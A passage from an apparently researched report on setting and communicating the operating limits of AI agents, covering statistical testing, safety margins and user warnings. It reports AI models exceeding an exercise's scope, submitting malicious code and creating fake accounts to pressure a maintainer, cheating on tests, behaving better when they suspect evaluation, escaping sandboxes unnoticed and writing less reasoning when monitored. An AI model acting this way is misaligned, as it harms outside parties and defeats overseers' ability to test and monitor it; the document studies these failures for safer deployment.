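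Armesto and Kolb do not say how steeply the threshold should rise, and their paper is conceptual, with no experiments. A deployer could start by setting an average loss *L* that it will accept per action. If a mistake costs *R*, the threshold becomes

$$\alpha(R) = 1-\frac{L}{R}$$

and showing that the agent meets it takes about 3*R*/*L* clean trials. Suppose that the furniture shop accepts an average loss of 5p per action.

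| Action | Cost of a mistake | Required success rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a voucher | £5 | 99% | 300 |
| Refund a small order | £50 | 99.9% | 3,000 |
| Refund a large order | £150 | 99.97% | 9,000 |

Under this rule, a lower refund limit also needs less evidence. The rule works less well for rare disasters, since most firms would rather have a thousand £50 losses than one of £50,000. For injuries, which have no agreed price, the shop would need to choose the threshold directly or keep the agent away from such cases.

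Armesto and Kolb's formula also requires an estimate of the probability. If the agent supplies that estimate, the deployer needs to check it against results. About 99% of the actions the agent rated 99% likely to be permitted should turn out to have been permitted. As another check, Armesto and Kolb propose rewording the rules slightly and measuring how much the envelope changes. If an agent may issue a refund under one wording but must ask first under another with the same meaning, the limit is not very stable.

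Even if each step is permitted, the whole sequence may not be. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an employee who may draft a payment or approve one, but may not do both for the same payment. A deployer therefore needs thresholds for whole workflows too. Making every rule stricter can only shrink the envelope, so the earlier evidence still covers what remains, but adding a tool creates actions that nobody has tested.

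### Choosing between several limits

A deployer will normally test several possible limits and publish the most useful one that passes, which makes it more likely that the published limit passed by luck. Suppose it tests ten settings separately, each with a true failure rate exactly at the maximum the deployer will accept. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, rather than the 5% that a 95% bound suggests.

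*Learn then Test* (2021), a method by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues, corrects for this. The deployer lists the candidate settings before the test and assumes each is unsafe until the data show otherwise. The method requires stronger evidence when there are more settings, to keep the chance of approving any unsafe one below, say, 5%. The simplest adjustment divides the 5% by the number of settings. With ten settings and an accepted failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a setting needs about 5,300 clean trials to pass instead of 3,000.

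Testing takes fewer trials when the settings have a natural order. The deployer tests the strictest setting first, then the next strictest, and stops at the first that does not pass. Each setting needs only the original 3,000 clean trials, provided the deployer fixed the order in advance. The shop could begin with answers to questions only, then add refunds of up to £20, then £50, and publish the last setting that passed. The method can also handle joint limits, because a setting can be a combination of input source, autonomy level and task type.

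Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues also developed *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which sets a single adjustable threshold. Suppose that the shop's agent gives each answer a confidence score and passes the conversation to staff when the score is below λ. Raising λ can only reduce the number of conversations in which the agent acts alone and gets it wrong. Let *k*(λ) be the number of such mistakes in *n* test conversations. For an accepted rate *r*, the shop chooses the smallest λ that satisfies

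$$\frac{k(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le r$$

With 999 test conversations and an accepted mistake rate of 1%, the threshold can be lowered until there are nine mistakes. If the accepted rate is 1 in 1,000, no mistakes can be allowed in the test.

This takes only 999 clean conversations, about a third of the number in the earlier calculation, because the guarantee is weaker. Conformal risk control keeps the failure rate at or below *r* on average across all the test samples the shop might have drawn, so a shop with an unlucky sample may end up above *r*. *Learn then Test* limits the chance of that, and is probably the better choice for a shop that will run one test and publish one limit. With both methods, the accepted failure rate is a share of all conversations, so an agent that passes most of them to staff could still make mistakes in a large share of those it handles alone.

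Both guarantees depend on use resembling testing. Conformal risk control requires the next conversation to be exchangeable with the test conversations, meaning that someone who saw them all in random order could not tell which one was new. *Learn then Test* usually assumes that all the conversations are independent draws from the same population. A sale that brings in a different kind of customer breaks these assumptions, as do a model update and an attacker who has studied the published limits.

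### Allowing for differences between test and use

More trials reduce statistical uncertainty, but they do nothing about a test that differs from real use. A deployer can allow for the difference by dividing the accepted failure rate *r* by a margin *M* before it calculates the number of clean trials:

$$n \approx \frac{3M}{r}$$

If the shop thinks real customers could cause five times as many mistakes as test customers, it needs about 15,000 test conversations without a mistake to support a rating of 1 in 1,000. That number depends on the factor of five, which is a guess. Engineers chose their factors for steel and capacitors using long records of failures, but AI deployers have no comparable records.

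Some evidence suggests that the margin should be large. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that agents do worse on messier tasks. Agents also did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam's benchmark-based horizon was 26.7 hours, while his figure for OpenAI works out to about 12 minutes.

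These are one commentator's estimates, and the benchmark figure is itself an extrapolation. The two sets of tasks differ, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. A 33-fold difference in task length also doesn't imply a 33-fold difference in failure rate. But even if Naam overestimated the gap by a factor of ten, a deployer who copied a limit from a benchmark would set it about three times too high.

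For prompt injection, tests could instead be harsher than real use. Anthropic points out that the attackers in its tests can practise on the same scenarios used to measure them and get many attempts, while real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try. A deployer might reasonably treat this as a margin already built into the test, but it would be guessing at the size, and real attackers may find methods that the testers did not.

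A pilot can replace part of the guess with a measurement. If an agent fails in 0.2% of test conversations and in 0.6% of conversations during a pilot alongside staff, the shop has evidence for a margin of at least three. It could then publish the bound from its tests and the margin separately, so that a customer who thinks three is too low can apply a larger margin. A pilot in spring would still not measure how the agent copes with December's customers.

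## Does a safety margin protect when AI failures are irregular or adversarial?

The shop's margin of three helps its customers only if staying below the tested limit makes failures rarer or less harmful. Capacitors are known to meet that condition because engineers have measured how their failure rate falls as voltage is reduced. There are several reasons to doubt that AI systems meet it, but different reasons apply to different limits. For example, an objection to relying on a cap on task difficulty may not apply to a cap on refunds.

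### Errors on easy tasks

Capping task difficulty lowers an AI system's failure rate only if the system fails more often on the excluded tasks than on the rest. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models fit this pattern less well than people expected. Several families of models, including OpenAI's GPT series, did worse on tasks that people find harder, but even the larger models still made mistakes on easy tasks. The researchers found no difficulty level at which users could stop checking the answers.

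*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion after cleaning up popular tests. On most of them, mislabelled or badly written questions caused most of the apparent errors. After the clean-up, almost every leading model of the time still made genuine mistakes on almost every test, although the tasks were simple.

Those models are now out of date, but more capable ones are not necessarily much more reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks with twelve measures of reliability, covering whether an agent behaves consistently from run to run, copes with small changes, fails predictably and keeps its errors within bounds. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

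*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested whether models can pick out easy tasks for a deployer by asking them to rate the difficulty of graduate economics exam problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. The models could identify the very hardest problems, but below that level their ratings had little relation to how often they succeeded. Adding a red herring cut accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, with the largest drop on problems the models had rated easy. Part of that pattern may be unavoidable, since a distraction cannot spoil an answer that would have been wrong anyway. On problems that a model normally solved at least half the time, accuracy fell by about 21 points.

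A simple task can also become dangerous because something in it is broken. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, which made it unsolvable. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. An office agent could face a similarly impossible task if someone deleted a file it needed, and no cap on task difficulty would exclude that case.

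Irregular failure is less of a problem for a deployer that tests each of a few recurring tasks and lists those that pass. But the list has no margin, because the deployer still knows little about a task that differs slightly from the ones that passed.

Failures also differ in how much harm they cause. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. If one failure in 1,000 is catastrophic, a tester who has collected 100 failures has about a 90% chance of having seen no catastrophic ones, and so will probably choose a margin that suits benign failures.

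### Attackers look for the weak point

An attacker looks for the messages that get through, unlike traffic on a bridge, which does not seek out the weakest beam. Suppose a system handles 999 kinds of message safely and always fails on one other kind. If ordinary users send all 1,000 kinds equally often, the failure rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who has found the bad kind can send only that and succeed every time. Even a tenfold margin on the ordinary failure rate does not prevent this unless it happens to exclude that kind of message. Willison makes a version of this point in his objection to tolerances in security.

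The best reply is to put the margin on the damage instead. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, or its "blast radius". If *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds and *D* is the most damage it could do, then

$$\text{expected loss} \le pD \le D$$

A deployer can therefore assume that every attack succeeds (*p* = 1) and reduce *D* until the loss is tolerable. The furniture shop caps refunds at £2,000 a day, so a fraud that went unnoticed for five days would cost it at most £10,000 in refunds. This works only if the payment software, rather than the model, enforces the cap, because a fraudster who can persuade the model to issue a refund can probably also persuade it to ignore a limit.

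AISI learned this in July 2026 from an incident that involved no attacker. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) described it, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The incident did no real-world harm.

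AISI first limited what the model could reach, rather than trying to make the model safer. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how the institute designs its tests. Without internet access, the same behaviour would probably have stayed inside the simulated network.

Asking a person to approve each action is a weaker form of protection. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, but users also paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, so an attacker's request could easily be approved along with the rest.

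Money is also easier to cap than information. A shop can cap an agent's refunds at £2,000 and try to recover them later, but it can't recall a leaked customer list, so it has to limit what the agent can read.

### Faults that do not come from wear

Khlaaf's warning that software failures come from design, not random breakdowns, is an objection to the engineering methods themselves. In a race condition, for example, two parts of a program wrongly use the same data at the same time, and only a change to the design will remove the fault.

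If Khlaaf is right, derating and redundancy, two of the engineer's usual tools, lose much of their value. Derating makes a capacitor last longer by slowing the process that ruins it, but a program has no such process to slow. Redundancy helps less because two copies of one program will often fail on the same input, whereas two sensors seldom fail at the same moment. A fault in a widely used model could likewise reach thousands of deployers at once, and each of them might have relied on its own margin.

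The reply is that a fixed fault can still produce a measurable failure rate, because the inputs that trigger it turn up at some frequency. If *q*(*x*) is the share of inputs that are of type *x*, and *f*(*x*) is how often the system fails on that type, then

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_x q(x)\,f(x)$$

In ordinary software, *f*(*x*), the probability that input *x* causes a failure, is usually 0 or 1. The Vietnamese bank's agent missed sanctions matches because a rule dropped the diacritics from names. In a country whose names have no diacritics, the same rule would have caused almost no such failures, because *q*, the distribution of inputs, would have been different. A failure rate measured in a test therefore depends on the users as well as the system, and a margin helps only if it changes which inputs arrive.

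*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) gives some idea of how systematic language models' failures are. It compared ordinary accuracy with the share of cases in which a model followed all ten instructions in a near-identical set.

| Instructions about the number of words | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 96% | 83% |
| All ten versions correct | 88% | 40% |
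| All ten correct if failures were independent | 66% | 16% |

The last row is the ordinary accuracy raised to the tenth power. Both models scored above that, so their failures cluster on particular instructions, much as Khlaaf would expect. But they scored below their ordinary accuracy, so small changes of wording matter too. A deployer who has tested one wording of a request should not assume the result holds when a customer words the request differently.

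Khlaaf still accepts some use of likelihoods. An example in the same paper gives biased output from a language model a likelihood of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, along with a severity rating. Khlaaf objects more narrowly to methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, which examines defects in individual components and can miss failures that arise from the behaviour of the whole system. Khlaaf recommends system-level risk assessment instead, which would still let a deployer cap the severity of failures.

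### Systems that nobody can fully specify

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering research firm, describes how engineers build things that have to work, such as a sensor for the sun's outer atmosphere. They begin by knowing exactly what the thing should do and in what conditions. They have a model that predicts its performance from its parts, and they run tests that produce plenty of data to compare with the model. They set margins late in this process, and those margins depend on the rest of it.

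Byrnes thinks this cannot work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a very able person. His example is an AGI told to build an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. If a system is valuable because it does things nobody has thought of, nobody can write down in advance what counts as doing them correctly.

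Byrnes objects to specifying only what the system must not do, such as breaking the law, because a capable system will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions it follows to the letter. If it follows the spirit of the list instead, one line would work as well as 300 pages. Nobody knows how to guarantee either kind of compliance.

A commenter on the post suggested aiming for very high reliability on much narrower tasks. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. The car might be 99.99% reliable there and 10% reliable in cold rain. He accepts that language models can become reliable at a specific thing in a specific situation, but says they lack robustness, the ability to cope when the situation changes.

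Byrnes here concedes most of what a modest rating needs. A rated operating envelope states that a system is meant for controlled conditions, and a furniture shop can do good business using it within them. Byrnes worries that companies have a huge financial incentive to use systems outside those conditions. His argument is strongest against rating a general-purpose agent that runs for months without supervision, because its maker could not describe the conditions it will meet, let alone test them.

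*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* reaches a similar view by reviewing 240 testing practices. It found eight assumptions behind them, including that testers know a system's inputs in advance and that repeated trials behave like independent draws from a stable process. Agents weaken all eight assumptions, so broad claims about a whole system lack support. Narrower claims may still be possible, including claims about a bounded mission or about rules that software can check as the agent runs. The paper infers most of this from the properties of agents, not from experiments.

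One of its invented examples shows how carefully even a narrow limit has to be drawn. A planning agent proposes reassigning two military units. The first move transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The second takes away the unit screening the main force, an hour before that force commits to action. A tester who sorts proposals by type would label both "reassign a unit" and might check only one.

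Another commenter on Byrnes's post recommended the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's methods, which start from unwanted outcomes and the situations in which they could happen. If lightning must never strike a machine, its designers can prevent it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm without specifying everything else it does. Deployers could use this approach today. For example, a company can recognise and prevent situations where its agent reads strangers' messages while able to send money, without a theory of how the agent thinks.

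### When a model suspects a test

A steel sample is as strong in a laboratory as in a bridge, but a language model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test. If it behaves better during tests, the tested limit is too high by an unknown amount.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of AI models. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

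A model may suspect it is being tested and still behave as usual, so the effect of that suspicion on its behaviour matters more than the suspicion itself. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) looked at Anthropic's audits, which use tools that read a model's internal states. The auditors judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema found almost nothing in the system card on whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. A deployer would need to know both to set a safety margin.

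A small experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. In half the comparison, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line | Ratio |
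|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 1.1 |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 4.9 |

A deployer whose test was as obvious as that line would need a margin of about five for Fable 5.2 and almost none for its predecessor, so no standard factor would suit both, even though they are successive versions of one product. The result is tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work in a single environment, with a line that peralice chose because it seemed the most likely to have an effect. Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task, which suggests that a low rate of cheating on obvious traps is a poor guide to the rate on subtler ones.

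The direction of the effect also varies. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. In these cases, believing it was in a test seems to have made its behaviour worse. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

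Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought the setting was a simulation. When a model notices that it is being tested, a failure should therefore still lower the rated limit as usual, but a pass should count for less.

Testers can also make their tests harder to notice. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for sabotage by models working as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, and examined whether the models could tell evaluation from deployment. A tool that AISI built to imitate a coding agent at work inside such a company substantially reduced how often models raised the possibility of a test. This makes a hidden difference between behavior in tests and in deployment less likely but cannot rule it out, because a model may notice a test without mentioning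 it.

A deployer also can't fully make up for doubtful tests by watching the agent in use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One such property is the agent's need to write out its reasoning. 凤凰网 reported that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, up from a previous best of about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

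### Why a rating must name its version

Successive versions of an AI model can differ far more than two batches of capacitors. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities, and also reports that the new version showed less sandbox-breaking behaviour. A rating based on the older version would describe the new one poorly. Some of the sandbox improvement might come from the model recognising that it was being tested, since cheema describes Mythos 5.2 as one of the most situationally aware of Anthropic's recent models.

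AISI's results are a warning against keeping an old rating after an upgrade and treating the improvement as extra margin. The institute asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. Still, the model showed less sandbox-breaking behaviour but was better at leaving a sandbox unnoticed when it tried. An old rating would therefore be too strict if the deployer was relying on the model not trying to escape, and too lenient if the deployer was relying on it being unable to escape unnoticed.

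A model's name may not be enough to identify the version a customer is using. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic supplies an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. Early tests found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, so the upgrade changed how often customers get answers from the older models. A rating for a security firm's use of Fable would have to cover both Fable and Opus 4.8.

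Tuning a model can also reduce its safety margin. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained to sound warmer. The warmer versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions and 4.9 points higher on general knowledge. A shop that wanted a friendlier agent could lose its margin through a change its staff considered stylistic.

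An agent that keeps a memory can drift from its test results even if nobody changes it. What it stores from earlier conversations affects its later behavior, so last month's results describe a slightly different system. The expiry date in the shop's envelope partly addresses this. The shop could also clear the agent's memory after each conversation, which would keep it closer to the system that staff tested, but customers would have to repeat themselves.

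### Where a margin is likely to work

Some limits depend more than others on how the model behaves. A refund cap limits the loss even if the model does the worst thing it can. A cap on task difficulty protects only if the model fails less often on easier tasks, which nobody has established.

| Limit | A more conservative setting | What its protection depends on | Is a margin useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
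| Permissions | Refund £50, not £150 | Other software blocking larger sums | Yes |
| Exposure | Read messages from signed-in customers only | The excluded messages being at least as risky as the rest | Yes, though less against a determined attacker |
| Reversibility | Hold each payment for a day | Someone checking before the day is over | Yes, if someone does check |
| Difficulty | Accept 10-minute tasks, not hour-long ones | Easier tasks failing less often | Weakly |
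| Topic | Answer delivery questions, not legal ones | Requests within a topic carrying similar risks | Weakly |

Reducing an agent's exposure helps more against irregular failures than against adversarial ones. If an agent handles *N* messages and fails on a share *p* of them, it fails *Np* times on average. Halving *N* halves the expected failures whatever *p* is, as long as the messages removed are typical, so the deployer benefits even if its estimate of *p* is bad. But someone with a working attack needs only one message, so the deployer has to rely on restricting the agent's permissions to limit the harm.

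Some limits on difficulty or topic can also reduce harm. A cap on the number of steps looks like a limit on difficulty, but it also gives the agent fewer chances to do harm, and that protection holds even if shorter tasks are no easier. A ban on legal claims limits the topic, but it may also keep an agent away from its most expensive mistakes. If a limit does not also reduce harm, a deployer can still publish it as advice about where the system works best, but should not count the gap below the tested limit as a safety factor.

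## How should limits be communicated to users?

Advice about where an AI system works best helps only the people who see it in time, understand it and act on it. A limit that software enforces, such as a cap on the refunds an AI agent can issue, depends less on people reading and following it, but a customer who reaches the limit still needs to know why the agent has stopped and what to do next.

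### Three readers, three decisions

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that a company should work out who will read a disclosure, and what those readers have to decide, before choosing what to include. They borrow the term "material" from financial reporting, where it describes information whose omission could reasonably change a reader's decision. Benchmark scores, for example, may be material to a researcher or a customer but mean little to most investors. Both writers have a stake in the subject, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope has it as a client. They write mostly about reports for investors, but their test works just as well for an operating envelope.

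| Reader | Decision | Material information |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer integrating a model | What to let it read and do, and what to block | Versions, tools, test conditions, attack success rates |
| Manager approving its use | Whether the benefit justifies the risk | Accepted failure rate, margin, largest plausible loss, who is responsible |
| End user | Whether to use it for this task, or to believe this answer | The one limit that applies now, and what to do instead |

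The furniture shop's sample envelope puts all of this in one document, which the shop should publish so that outsiders can check it. But a customer asking about a sofa doesn't need the model version or the accepted failure rate.

The deployer has to write the statement of limits for end users, because a model card does not cover what the deployer has added. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), some users asked the assistant whether it could run code or make pictures, and it sometimes claimed abilities it did not have. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. Deployers should therefore put the system's limits in fixed text on the screen rather than rely on the model to explain them.

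Managers, by contrast, have too much material. For *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading each. They tried to fit the most useful parts of each release onto something the size of a Pokémon card so people could compare models at a glance.

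AI systems are hard to compare because developers run different tests, or run the same test with different tools and settings, and scores on several familiar benchmarks now bunch near the top. A picture card could still help a manager draw up a shortlist, but two numbers in the same box look comparable even when they come from different tests. The format might suit a single product's operating envelope better, because knowing what a system "may read" and "may do alone" is useful without a ranking.

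### What warnings change

Most chatbots give end users one generic sentence about their limits. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested such a warning on 186 medical students in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. The students diagnosed three deliberately ambiguous cases, then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other diagnosis. Half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

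The trial does not show that such warnings never work. The students gave the advice only about half as much weight as people did in earlier research, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. The margin of error was also wide enough to hide a fairly large effect in either direction.

More detailed warnings do change attitudes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the generic warning at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other four first read cards that each described a risk and included an example conversation. The cards covered either general or health risks, with or without an explanation of how language models produce those risks. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations and answered questions on five-point scales.

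| Average rating out of 5 | Generic sentence | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards clearly lowered trust, and health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. Explaining the mechanism made no statistically significant difference. The cards did not make people more confident about when to use AI, although Zhou and colleagues had expected them to. Confidence fell slightly, but the drop could easily be due to chance. Among people who did better on a two-question test of AI knowledge, those who saw the cards were more confident than those who saw only the generic sentence, so the same text may help a manager more than a customer.

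No product could copy this treatment, because each card stayed on screen for at least five seconds and participants had to rate the card's importance and later write a short reflection. The experiment also didn't measure whether people went on to reject wrong answers, only what they felt.

Readers can also tell more easily what to do with a specific warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used two versions of a warning. In the general version, people read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate. In the specific version, they also read that, in this conversation, the AI had instructions to persuade them to agree (or disagree) with a particular question. Someone who reads the specific version knows which way to discount the answer. Zhou and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening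 messages worked better when they included advice on how to respond. This is a good reason to put an alternative next to every limit.

There is less evidence on where a warning should go. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026), a school student, showed 52 people short passages of advice and had them rate the disclaimer's influence on them out of 5. The ratings were 3.12 with no disclaimer, 3.23 with a small one at the end, 3.40 with a bold one at the end and 3.26 with a banner at the top, and the differences were not statistically significant. Because participants gave a rating of 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, the ratings are probably weak evidence about any of the placements.

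Todkar also suggests that people had learned to ignore banners, but the study did not follow anyone over time. Anthropic has better evidence of habituation. It found that Claude Code users paid less attention to permission requests as they saw more of them. This suggests that a system should show a limit only when someone is about to reach it, because users soon stop noticing a sentence that appears under every answer.

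### Stated uncertainty and reliance

A good warning should make people reject wrong answers and keep accepting right ones. Few experiments produce both effects. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and answered again. The advice came in one of four forms: plain, with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance without a direct answer.

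The three altered forms reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, good or bad. Only the disclaimer helped people judge better when to follow advice, and only on the logic questions. In some conditions, people also became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting advice.

Showing uncertainty in more detail can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at finding errors. A coarser display, which marked uncertainty on "relations", led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

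*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to a system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. If a system is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, about one in five of those answers is wrong, and users can't tell which from the score. A limit by topic or source avoids this problem because a customer can recognise a legal question without estimating a probability. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to avoid percentages and statistical jargon in most situations.

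Training does not remove the need for clear limits. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free ones.

Showing people a particular weakness seems more promising. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested five introductions to an AI system by asking 418 people in the UK to judge its predictions about 15 skin lesions. One introduction demonstrated that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could change the prediction a great deal. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions tracked the system's actual performance. However, the set of cases that people happened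 to see explained much more of the variation than the introduction did, and their ratings did not get steadily closer over the 15 cases.

### Can people work out the limits for themselves?

If users could learn from a system's successes where it was likely to fail, a deployer would have less need to publish limits. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of learning in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They start from the fact that people choose which questions to give a model. Let *t* be 1 if model *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it does not, and let *h*(*x*|*f*) be the share of its use that people devote to that question. Then

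$$\text{performance in use} = \sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

A better model can therefore do worse in practice. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. If people use the first only for arithmetic, it is always right. If they conclude that the second is good at all mathematics and divide their questions equally among the three subjects, it is right two-thirds of the time. If people followed a published limit that excluded single-variable calculus, the second model's accuracy would rise to 100% without any change to the model.

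Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples in which someone saw a model's answer to one question and predicted how it would do on another. When mistakes had serious consequences, people became overconfident about the largest models after seeing only a few answers.

People expect AI to find the same things difficult as they do. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) had participants assign 60 mathematics problems to either a person or ChatGPT 3.5. The problems were of two types. The AI solved 66% of each, while people solved 78% of the first type and 23% of the second, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the second. But 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for both types when it had a name and typed out its answers like a person, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The groups had fewer than 60 people each and the model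 is long out of date, but the participants' mistake was about which problems an AI will fail, and that is still hard to predict because newer models also fail on some easy tasks. A deployer that gives its agent a friendly human manner may make the agent's limits harder for users to learn.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found a weaker effect of difficulty in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

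| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the success rate multiplied by 50 cents. Going from one error to five cuts the tool's expected value by 20 cents, but people lowered their bids by only 6. They had to write their own prompts, so doubts about their own skill may have lowered all the bids. Bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. People learned to use an unreliable tool somewhat less, but the change was much smaller than its record justified.

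Some errors are also hard to spot when they happen. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to assess 15 pieces of medical advice from a chatbot. Only 11% accepted bad advice about heartburn, but 36% accepted bad advice about a headache with visual disturbance. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The survey did not vary its conditions independently, and its authors rather than clinicians decided which advice was inaccurate. But a user who believes a wrong answer will count it as a success, and may then trust the chatbot more.

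### Medical disclaimers have become rare

Chatbots have largely stopped including disclaimers in medical answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou measured this in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) by giving 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

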